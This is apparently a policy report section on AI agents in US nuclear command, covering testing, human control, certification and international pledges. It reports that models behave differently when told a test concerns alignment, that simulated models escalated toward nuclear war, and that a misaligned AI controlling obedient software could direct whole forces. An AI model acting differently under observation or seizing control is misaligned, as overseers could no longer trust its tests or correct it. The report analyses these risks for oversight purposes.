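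Testers also need to ask the same question many times. If an agent recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs, a single test has an 80% chance of missing it, and five tests still have a 33% chance. It takes 14 runs to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once, and about 300 for a fault that appears in 1% of runs. But repetition will not reveal a consistent bias. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with the butcher's thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight every time. They saw something similar in Napoleonic war games, in which France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. An agent that repeated history like this might look well informed in every exercise based on a past crisis, so testers should include crises that depart from the historical record.

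*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) examined 20 models and found that their judgements about war changed when the question mentioned a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend. The models gave lower ratings, and for nine of them civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. The paper warns against treating its low scores as evidence that a model is safe for military use. Evaluators should not state the purpose of a test, and the results would be more reliable if it looked like ordinary staff work.

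If the Air Force compared battle staffs working with and without the agents, it could also plant a few errors in the agents' summaries and count how many the staff catch, first with plenty of time and then under a deadline. Some errors should make an attack look more likely and others less likely, so that a staff cannot score well by rejecting every alarming summary.

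## Is a human in the loop enough?

A nuclear launch has a human in the loop if it cannot happen until a person acts to cause it. The president's sole authority to order one already meets that definition, and would still meet it if AI agents wrote every word he read before giving the order.

Governments use several terms for what they want to preserve. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) lists "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop", "human control" and "meaningful human control", and finds that states do not share an understanding of what they mean. People who use these terms may be making any of three demands:

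- A person must take the final step, such as giving the launch order.
- That person must be able to understand the software's output and reject it.
- People must also control the information and options that reach the decision maker.

### How a launch could meet only one demand

Suppose that, some years from now, the president is 15 minutes into an apparent missile attack and has two minutes left to decide. A model that combines satellite and radar data gives a 97% chance that 120 missiles are heading for the American silos. An agent has turned this into a one-page briefing with three possible strikes. The president asks the head of Strategic Command whether he believes the warning. The general has the same page and can't find out in two minutes which readings produced the 97%. He says confidence is high. The president chooses the smallest strike and reads out his identity code, and the war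 room sends the order.

A person took the final step, but neither the president nor the general could judge the warning for himself, because all their evidence came from the model. Software also controlled what information reached them. The agent had left out a note that engineers had changed the satellites' settings that morning. It had also treated the attack as real, so the briefing did not mention waiting as an option, though the president was still free to wait.

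Each fault needs a separate fix. With a separate radar display, the general would have grounds to challenge the 97% figure, but the page would still list only strikes. Officers who wrote the options themselves would probably include waiting, but they still could not check the warning.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cybersecurity policy, describes a similar chain, automated from the sensors to a confident recommendation. He writes that it "technically satisfies" a requirement for a human in the loop. He also argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the test data of November 1979 for a real attack. That depends on where the system got its data. A system using the same feed as NORAD's displays would have made the mistake, but one connected directly to the satellites and radars,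 which had detected nothing, probably would not have.

### Is the final decision the main safeguard?

Senior officers usually present the human decision as the essential safeguard, as General Cotton did when he promised to keep a human in the loop. There is a good argument for this. A person at the end of the chain can catch errors that no designer expected, as officers did in 1979 and 1980. The rule is also simple, and an official who broke it would know it.

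In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) supports this rule. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. But he wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts might escalate.

Alice Saltini, who advises governments on AI and nuclear risk, thinks a human decision is a much weaker safeguard than it appears if software has shaped everything leading up to it. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that pledges of human control alone offer little more than "an illusion of safety". Errors can spread through several systems before anyone notices, and software can work faster than people can supervise it. Operators may also trust the software too much or too little. An officer who has seen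 a model give five false warnings may ignore a sixth that is correct.

Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, adds that software outside NC3 can also influence nuclear decisions. The false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 came from ordinary intelligence work, so a pledge covering only nuclear systems would not have applied to it. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022) argues more generally that a decision is the output of a process. Changing the inputs can change the decision, even if the same person still makes it.

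Cotton's position is closer to Saltini's than it first seems, because his promise also covers actions critical to "informing" the president. It is harder to say what a person has to do during those actions. An officer who forwards an AI agent's summary without reading the original reports is in the loop but adds only delay. Lin notes that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early warnings or recommending targets.

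The demand for control over information can also go too far. Presidents have always relied on summaries, and software already turns satellite readings into missile tracks. A rule that people must process every piece of information themselves would shut down the existing warning system.

Lin takes a more practical approach and lists six features that make a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to three tasks. Lin treats predictive maintenance as relatively safe and recommending courses of action as riskier, but most of the judgements in the table are not his.

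| Feature that lowers the risk | Maintenance forecasts | Sorting messages in a crisis | Drafting strike options in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Yes | Yes, with email | Only loosely |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Very little | Very little |
| There is a clear right answer | Yes; the part fails or it doesn't | Sometimes | No |
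| Work can continue without the AI | Yes | Yes, if staff stay in practice | Yes, with prepared options |
| People can limit the damage from a failure | Yes | If they notice in time | Not after a launch |

Lin does not combine the six into a score because they measure different things, but a use with more of them is easier to justify. Sorting messages is the hardest of the three tasks to judge. Companies have years of experience with it, but a lost email rarely matters as much as a lost message recalling bombers. Their success may therefore make the military task look safer than it is.

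### The president as a target

Sole authority creates another weakness, because an enemy only has to change what one person believes to influence the launch decision. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explores this danger for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. It draws on interviews with 32 specialists and reports the range of their views, not a consensus.

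Several interviewees feared that the president would make "good decisions based on bad information". An enemy could feed him false information to provoke a mistaken retaliation. It could also make him doubt a real attack, or the readiness and loyalty of his own forces. Interviewees suggested that the enemy might use fake audio or video of people he trusts, hack the organisations that supply his information, or physically attack selected sensors.

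Friendly software could cause a similar problem by accident. One interviewee warned that a language model can produce a polished, detailed briefing instantly. A president used to human staff work might assume that experienced people had weighed the evidence when nobody had. A president who had never rehearsed a nuclear decision would be more likely to rely on the briefing.

Shaw and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". They recommend a national commission and closer work with technology companies, but do not propose ending sole authority. Bruce Blair, by contrast, wanted stronger checks on that authority.

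Torges (2026) makes a more general version of the argument in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought. In a human army, an order passes through many people, and each makes it more specific. Nearly all of them obey, but any one can question a strange order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. If software that always obeys replaced them, a bad order would meet no resistance. In the extreme case, a hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI system that gained control at the top could direct the whole force.

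Torges is mainly concerned with automated conventional forces, such as swarms of drones. An agent on the E-4C could replace some of the battle staff, though it would not replace the people who launch missiles. If agents allowed the Air Force to fly with ten fewer officers, ten fewer people could question an order before it went out.

### Could software restrain a president?

Software might also make a launch less likely by discouraging a rash or mistaken president. The most hopeful version of this argument is that a purely rational system would conclude that cooperation serves everyone better than war. Kritik Bakış' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) reports that some AI specialists think a system in Washington or Beijing could reach that conclusion about the United States and China.

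The experiments so far give little support to this hope. In Payne's simulated crises, no model made a concession. Saltini cites another simulation in which a model gave this reason for moving towards nuclear conflict: "I just want to have peace in the world." A model with the goal of peace may still choose violence if it predicts that violence will bring peace sooner.

Torges makes a narrower proposal that doesn't rely on a model's wisdom. He suggests that parts of an automated force could refuse orders on limited grounds, such as illegality, as soldiers can. This would be difficult with nuclear weapons because the software would have to judge within seconds whether a strike was legal, which may depend on its purpose, its targets and the expected civilian deaths. In the benchmark by Scale AI's staff and CSIS, models often gave different answers to the same question, and whether an order is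 carried out should not depend on which answer comes up. The software could also block a lawful order, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to find a way to trigger a refusal.

A safer design would let the software flag problems but not block any action. It could warn that the radars had not confirmed an attack, or that the briefing had left out the option to wait. Designers could allow it to recommend delay but never a strike. A mistaken recommendation to strike could start a nuclear war, whereas if the software wrongly recommended delay during a real attack, the United States might lose some silo missiles but could still respond with its submarines. The president could ignore the warnings, and probably would if the software issued one every time.

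AI can also support human control by helping to screen the people who handle nuclear weapons. Lin points to the Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program, which continuously checks whether they remain fit to do so. AI could search large amounts of information for signs of trouble and pass them to a human reviewer, or recognise authorised people by how they walk. That might stop an unreliable officer from reaching a weapon. The programme does not cover the president, so these checks would not guard against an unreliable one.

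### Who should answer for the decision?

The case for human authority is also moral. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, published by The Defence Horizon Journal, argues that decisions to attack, including with tactical nuclear weapons, must be traceable, and that people must make the final decision and be accountable for it. If software chose the targets, millions of people might die without anyone having decided to kill them. The programmer could blame the data, the officer could blame the program, and the president could blame them both.

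Lin adds that wisdom, compassion and mercy belong in a nuclear decision. He thinks people who feel no fear of nuclear war or horror at its effects are probably the wrong people to make that decision. He leaves open whether a computer could ever have these qualities, but does not expect one to have them in the foreseeable future.

One could reply that accountability would mean little after a nuclear war. The president might be dead, the courts might not exist, and no punishment could match the harm. If software could reduce the chance of an accidental war, requiring a human to make the decision might get people killed for the sake of having someone to blame.

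This reply is strong against the argument that humans should have authority because they can be punished, but weaker against the argument that responsibility makes them careful. A president who knows he will be responsible for millions of deaths has a reason to hesitate, even if he doesn't expect a trial. A nuclear war might also be limited enough to leave a working government that could investigate it.

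Congress can also hold officials accountable in peacetime for approving the software, setting its permissions and accepting its known faults. This matters because blame tends to fall on the last person who used a system. A duty officer who had 30 seconds to approve a summary should not carry all the blame for an error she had no way of finding.

### Why approval is not enough

*The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, argues that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure. Its example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. The machine often stopped with an unclear error message, and operators had to press a key to continue. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got used to restarting the machine, sometimes hundreds of times a day. One operator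 restarted it repeatedly during a real malfunction and gave a patient several overdoses. The machine's software faults caused six overdose accidents, three of them fatal.

Military staff can fall into the same habit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes an operator who has to approve 1,000 recommended targets in a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves 29 seconds for each. The center also asks what Stanislav Petrov would have done if he had faced dozens of confident AI alerts.

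A person needs more than time to reject an AI output. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that people may lack both the time and the autonomy to assess AI recommendations on target selection. An officer may see that a summary is weak but approve it because her commander expects an answer, or because she has to justify rejections but not approvals. Requiring a short reason for both would at least remove that difference.

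### Evidence that bypasses the AI

An officer can challenge a model more easily if she has information the model did not process. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and loses the differences in viewpoint that help people notice mistakes. Five officers who read the same AI summary may be little more likely to catch its mistakes than one.

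For missile warning, the remedy is to give some officers satellite and radar data that no shared model has combined, much as Strategic Air Command did after the alarms of 1980. The officers who check should also write down their own assessment before they see the model's, because seeing a score of 97% would influence how they read an unclear radar track.

Messages need a different approach because there are so many of them. Staff could search the original reports about a site before telling the president that an enemy had attacked it. In the northern radar station example, that search would have found the generator's fuel leak without anyone reading all 200 reports. The search tool would have to work independently of the agent's ranking, or the leak might stay near the bottom.

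Links to sources, counts of separate witnesses and labels on AI-written text would also help staff check the agent's claims. These would help more than a general account of how the model works, which is hard to produce. Saltini writes that engineers cannot yet make large models interpretable without losing some performance.

Nobody can check a 70% chance of nuclear attack the way forecasters check a 70% chance of rain, because nuclear attacks are too rare. A display that listed the evidence for and against an attack, along with what was missing, such as "no radar coverage yet", would be less misleading than one that gave a probability.

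### Practice with wrong outputs

Staff need practice with these tools to use them well in a crisis. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a standard way to test AI before nuclear forces rely on it. It focuses on false statements by models, people's tendency to defer to models, and information security. It recommends testing AI under conditions close to real use, when operators may be tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on both the software and its operators.

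Those tests would show only how a staff performed at the time. Skills fade, so regular training should also include planted errors and hours without the agents. The exercises would have to run on separate equipment, because realistic false warnings on a live command post could be mistaken for a real attack, as happened in 1979.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that five organisations write the framework, including Strategic Command and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads. Strategic Command would then apply it with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which already oversees AI testing. But that office also signed a separate $500 million agreement with Scale AI, and a buyer committed to a supplier's products may be slow to reject one of them. A tester that is outside the purchasing offices and can stop deployment would be more credible.

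### Certification and a limit on risk

The Air Force already certifies equipment and software for nuclear missions, which means specialists check that they meet safety and reliability requirements before units may rely on them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires "rigorous" checking of hardware and software and realistic tests, according to The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*. That directive may not cover an agent that only writes summaries. The Air Force has not said whether Scale AI's agents will need nuclear certification.

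Engineers could certify one version of a language model for one task, with fixed permissions and data sources. A new version, or a new task for the old version, would need another review.

Saltini and Pan want certification to include a numerical limit, modelled on the regulation of civil nuclear power. American regulators at first mainly required particular safety features. After a major study in 1975, they began to estimate the probability of whole chains of failures. By 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than a one-in-a-million chance of a large release of radioactive material per year of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that countries could agree on a similar limit for accidental nuclear launch, such as one in 10 million per year, and each decide how to meet it.

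Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram of what could happen after an initial failure and how likely each branch is. The table gives a simple example, with invented numbers, in which a model produces a false alarm.

| Step | Officers check the source data | Officers usually defer to the software |
|---|---|---|
| A model invents a serious threat | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
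| Other software fails to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Officers fail to catch it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leaders order a launch because of it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of an accidental launch per year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million |

The same software meets the limit with an attentive staff but misses it by a factor of five with a deferential one, even though both have a human in the loop. A full estimate would also include the risks from every other possible initial failure.

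Saltini and Pan concede that these techniques have limitations in assessing people, organisations and safety culture. The method is weakest in these areas, and the result in this example is most sensitive to them. No test could confirm a figure of 1 in 10 million, and an official under pressure to approve a system could change the answer by adjusting one guess. The tree can still help find which step matters most. Saltini and Pan think that even a failed attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control were not enough.

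### Limits on the agent and on the person giving orders

Torges sorts the safeguards that nuclear states have developed into three types. Integrity of command ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, for example by checking codes. Containment limits the damage that one compromised part can cause. Soundness of command means checking the order itself, either by requiring more than one person's agreement or by allowing people further down the chain of command to refuse.

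For an E-4C agent, integrity would mean that its output could never pass as an order. It should have no access to the codes or to the equipment that sends emergency action messages. Staff should also be able to check that nobody has altered its model or instructions since it was certified.

Containment would mean giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarises messages needs to read them but not to delete or send them. The system should keep a record that the agent cannot change, and a person should be able to switch the agent off without switching off the radios. Using the same model for every task would weaken containment, because one hidden flaw could affect the warnings, the summaries and the options together.

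Soundness is harder to achieve because it limits the person at the top. Torges argues that commanders have good reasons to support integrity and containment, which protect their own control. They often resist checks on their orders, and such checks usually require their agreement. The American nuclear system fits this pattern, since one person can decide on a missile launch, though it takes several to carry out a valid order.

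Requiring a second person's consent would make a mistaken or reckless launch less likely, but would also make it easier to prevent a justified response. Suppose an enemy has a 10% chance of deceiving any one official. If the president decides alone, the enemy has a 10% chance of provoking a false launch and a 10% chance of preventing a real response. If two people must agree and the enemy has to deceive them separately, the chance of a false launch falls to 1%, but the chance that at least one of them blocks a real response rises to 19%. A country with submarines that can respond later may reasonably accept the higher risk of a blocked response in return for the lower risk of a false launch.

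The benefit of a second person disappears if both people rely on the same false summary. The second person would need separate advisers and a source of evidence that bypassed the shared AI. She would also need to be reachable, and senior officials often have not been in exercises. One compromise would require her consent only if no nuclear weapon had yet exploded on American or allied territory. This would cover launches based on a warning, where a false alarm is most dangerous, and let the president respond alone after an attack.

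### Questions the Air Force could answer

Consent to a launch is a matter for the president and Congress, but the Air Force controls most of the other safeguards on the E-4C. It could describe them without publishing the model, its instructions, the sensors' limits or the aircraft's communications. These questions need only short answers:

1. Will the agents process missile warnings, or rank or draft nuclear options?
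2. Can an agent send a message, alter a record or operate another system without a person's approval?
3. Can the battle staff reach the original messages and sensor data by a route that does not depend on the agents?
4. Does AI-written text keep its label and its links to sources when somebody forwards or rewrites it?
5. Do crews practise with false outputs, and with the agents switched off?
6. Will the agents need nuclear certification, and will every update need it again?
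7. Who tests the agents apart from Scale AI and the office that bought them, and can that tester stop their use?
8. Does the Air Force plan to fly with a smaller battle staff because of the agents?

The first answer is the most sensitive, because an enemy would learn from a "yes" that the agents were worth attacking. If the answer is "no", saying so would reassure Americans and foreign governments with little risk. The other answers would reveal rules and habits more than technical weaknesses. If an enemy learned that crews practise without the agents, it would, if anything, have less reason to attack the agents.

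Only people with security clearances could verify the answers. Congress's auditor could examine the agents before the Air Force puts them on an operational aircraft and publish its main findings, as it did after examining NORAD's warning computers.

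## What have governments promised about human control?

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France have also promised to keep people involved in the actions that inform the decision. None of these promises is in a treaty, and outsiders cannot check whether governments keep them.

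### American policy and law

The Biden administration made the broadest American promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. The review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise therefore also covers orders such as a recall of bombers. The review does not list the critical actions, so an official could treat an attack assessment as critical and a summary of incoming messages as routine, even if the summary convinced the president that a war had begun.

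A posture review is policy, not law, so a new administration can replace it without a vote in Congress. General Cotton repeated the promise to the Senate in March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term. This is good evidence that the promise survived the change of administration, but the testimony is 21 months old and Cotton has since left Strategic Command. His successor, Admiral Correll, has spoken more loosely of coordinating autonomous systems with human control.

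In October 2024 President Biden made the promise an instruction by issuing a national security memorandum on AI. Its accompanying framework barred the Pentagon and intelligence agencies from several uses of AI, including removing the human in the loop from those critical actions.

A president can withdraw such an instruction at any time. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office and soon ordered a review of the policies that came from it. The review covered the memorandum because Biden's order had called for it, so the status of the nuclear prohibition is uncertain.

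Congress put a narrower commitment into the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. An AI agent that authenticated launch orders might well conflict with this policy, but one that wrongly told the president an attack was under way would not.

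Section 1638 is still law, but it is only a statement of policy that creates no penalty and requires no inspections. The fiscal 2026 act does not seem to have added a firm ban on AI in launch decisions, since senators were still trying to enact one in June 2026.

### Faster adoption under the present administration

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a military AI strategy that puts speed ahead of caution. One of its projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. The strategy has no separate rule for nuclear command. It also requires purchasing officials to write AI contracts that permit "any lawful use", so that suppliers cannot impose their own limits.

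Under such a contract, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies limit the software, so the gaps in section 1638 matter more. If neither stops an agent from drafting nuclear options, a supplier that objected could no longer rely on its terms of service to prevent it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused these terms. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and told the armed services to stop using its models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, defended the decision to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026. According to The Cipher Brief, he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management, "directing interceptions" and weapons development.

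A defence official told The Washington Post that, earlier in the dispute, Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly replied that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to missile defence uses. Both versions concern stopping a missile rather than launching one, and the argument led to no rule on AI in nuclear command.

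The dispute showed that contracts can set limits. The Cipher Brief reports that the White House chief of staff overruled the Pentagon over Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The revised contract drops the phrase "any lawful use" and restricts the processing of data on Americans. The Air Force could also use a contract to limit what Scale AI's agents do in nuclear command, and it would have clearer remedies for a breach than anyone has for a broken pledge.

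### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It makes no general exception for nuclear weapons, so a nuclear missile that chose its own target would need a special review. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software on the E-4C that summarised messages or drafted nuclear strike options would probably fall outside it.

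Michael told the senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing new threats and lessons from the war with Iran. He wants the policy to account for different levels of risk and expects it to change more often. He offered examples of weapons that might need new rules, but no draft text.

One of his examples could affect a nuclear crisis. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, may include a space-based interceptor that can hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. In Bruce Blair's timetable, satellites take about a minute to detect a launch, and the warning teams take three more minutes to assess it. That would leave the interceptor at most 30 seconds between detection and impact, so it would have to fire long before the warning teams finished their assessment.

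A promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons would not cover the interceptor, because it isn't a nuclear weapon. But if it destroyed a test missile or a rocket carrying a satellite, China might think the United States had started a war. A revised directive could reduce that danger by allowing the interceptor to fire automatically only if a person had switched it to that mode during a crisis, but the risk would remain during the crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

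### A ban that is not yet law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft prohibits using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Four members of Congress from both parties sought such a ban in 2023. The Senate ban would be legally binding, unlike the posture review, but it would cover much less of the process.

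Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill eight days earlier that would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, which the committee left out. Suppose an AI agent chose 40 targets for a limited strike and the president approved the list a minute later. The committee's ban would permit this because the president made the decision to launch, but Gillibrand's bill would probably forbid it because software chose the targets. The bill's effect on the programs planners already use to match weapons to targets would depend on how it defined AI.

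Other parts of the committee's draft could matter more for agents on a command aircraft. They would require that people be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of how software selected targets, and collect reports of failures and near misses. It is unclear how many of these duties would apply to software that only advises. If they did, investigators could find out why an agent left a vital message off a page.

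The committee also wants the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The same draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, which would give the office more to test, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports. The two chambers were still negotiating a common text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Negotiators may drop a provision that only one chamber wants.

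Congress also has little time, because both bills will lapse if it does not pass the act before the new members take their seats. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain because Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and the parties disagree about spending and Iran. The ban was not law by early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon was still planning at that point to send proposals to Congress later that month.

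### Britain, France, China and Russia

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain and France pledged with the United States to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out their own decisions on nuclear use. This is close to the American wording and also doesn't define which actions are critical. Britain has also promised to keep its nuclear weapons under "human political control" whatever use it makes of AI. That promise keeps a politician in charge of the arsenal but doesn't specify how much software may shape the politician's decision.

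The United States has had mixed success in persuading other countries to adopt the broader wording. It included the wording in the first version of a declaration on military AI in February 2023. The revised version that November, which dozens of countries have since endorsed, omitted it. The wording appeared in a non-binding document from a summit in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not endorse the document.

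China accepted a narrower commitment two months later. On 16 November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government is known to have withdrawn from this statement, but it has no legal force. It also covers only the decision itself, so Chinese or American software could assess a warning, choose targets and recommend a strike without violating it.

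Russia has made no comparable AI pledge that other governments generally cite. Its published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which implies human control but sets no limits on software. Russia seems to have kept Perimeter, the partly automated Soviet system for retaliation. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly urged Russia and China to match the Western promise. China's statement that November partly matched that promise.

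In October 2026, India's delegate, Manish Tewari, told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the statement by Biden and Xi, this covers the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The United Nations resolution

The UN General Assembly first addressed the subject directly in a resolution that Mexico proposed, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that contain AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell other governments how they carry out those policies, but only voluntarily and without harming their own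 national security.

The General Assembly resolution has the widest scope of these commitments because it applies to whole systems, including warning and communications. It also lists hallucinations, automation bias and shorter response times as dangers. But resolutions of this kind are recommendations, even when they use the word "demands".

The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They include six of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except China, India and Pakistan. The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

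The American delegation's most quoted reason for opposition was its fear of a "global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology. It gave this reason when explaining its vote on a separate resolution about military AI in general. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, sees the vote on the nuclear text as part of the same outlook. This is plausible, though the quoted explanation doesn't mention nuclear command.

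Britain and France's no votes are harder to explain, because the resolution quotes their own pledge. They may have objected to extending human control from critical actions, which they can define for themselves, to entire command systems. They may also have objected to the statement that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government could object to both points and still believe that a person should decide on a launch.

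### What happened in 2026

The 2025 resolution put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for 2026 but did not oblige anyone to accept new limits. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control of military AI. The United States objected that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence". Supporters of international rules plan to continue their efforts at a summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

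The NPT's next review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed commitment on AI. This matters because consensus would have required the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, all members of the treaty, to accept the same wording.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, as WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports. They said AI could add to the danger in areas including early warning and command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

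Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, argued for limits at a forum held before that conference. He said governments will have to track how complex software behaves as well as interpret other countries' intentions (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). For example, if American bombers suddenly moved, Russian officials would have to work out whether the president had ordered it or staff had acted on an AI agent's mistake. Fausto accepted that AI could also help identify threats more accurately.

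Some Latin American governments want to go further than human control. *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) describes a regional effort to keep AI out of nuclear command entirely, building on the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. A complete ban would be simpler to define than "critical actions", but it would rule out low-risk uses, such as predicting when a radio will fail. No nuclear-armed state has shown interest in it.

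Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a promise of more talks within two years. About 100 countries wanted regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Even a strong treaty on weapons that select their own targets might not cover software that helps staff choose targets for a person to approve.

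In September 2026 the United States announced AI talks with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. These talks between the two leading AI powers may be the most promising recent step. The channel could help if faulty software made one country's forces behave in an alarming way, but the announcement did not limit what either country may build.

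### Do any of the promises cover advice?

The table compares the commitments. The last column concerns an agent that summarises reports or recommends actions but cannot send an order.

| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force | Standing in early December 2026 | Does it limit an agent that only advises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Policy | Repeated in March 2025 | Possibly, if its task counts as critical |
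| US framework, 2024 | The same actions | Presidential instruction | Uncertain | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Section 1638, 2024 | The carrying out of the president's decisions; AI should not weaken weapons or message checks | Law, but only a statement of policy | In force | No |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | The decision to start a launch or detonation | Would be binding law | Not enacted | The ban would not; the draft's other duties might |
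| British and French pledge, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing their decisions | Political promise | No known withdrawal | Possibly |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | No known withdrawal | No |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Entire nuclear command systems | Recommendation | Adopted; the US, Russia, Britain and France opposed it in committee | Yes, in principle |
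| Indian statement, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | Current | No |

Suppose an AI agent aboard a command aircraft condenses 200 reports into one page for the president's conference, and the page appears on the president's screen before any officer has read it. The United States may then have broken the promise in the posture review. A government lawyer could reply that the president is himself the human in the loop, and the review's wording does not settle whether that is enough.

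Now suppose a colonel has 20 seconds to read the page before she forwards it. The American promise would almost certainly allow this, because nothing reaches the president until she acts. The British and French wording might be harder to satisfy, because it requires "control" as well as "involvement", and she can hardly control a summary when she has not seen the 200 reports behind it. But neither government has explained what it means by "control".

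Even read strictly, the broad promises would require people to work alongside the agent but would not keep it off the aircraft or stop it from recommending a strike. A government that wanted to limit AI advice would have to name the tasks, as Gillibrand's bill does with targeting. A government could, for instance, bar AI from ranking nuclear options or combining the two separate sources of missile warning.

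### Could anyone check?

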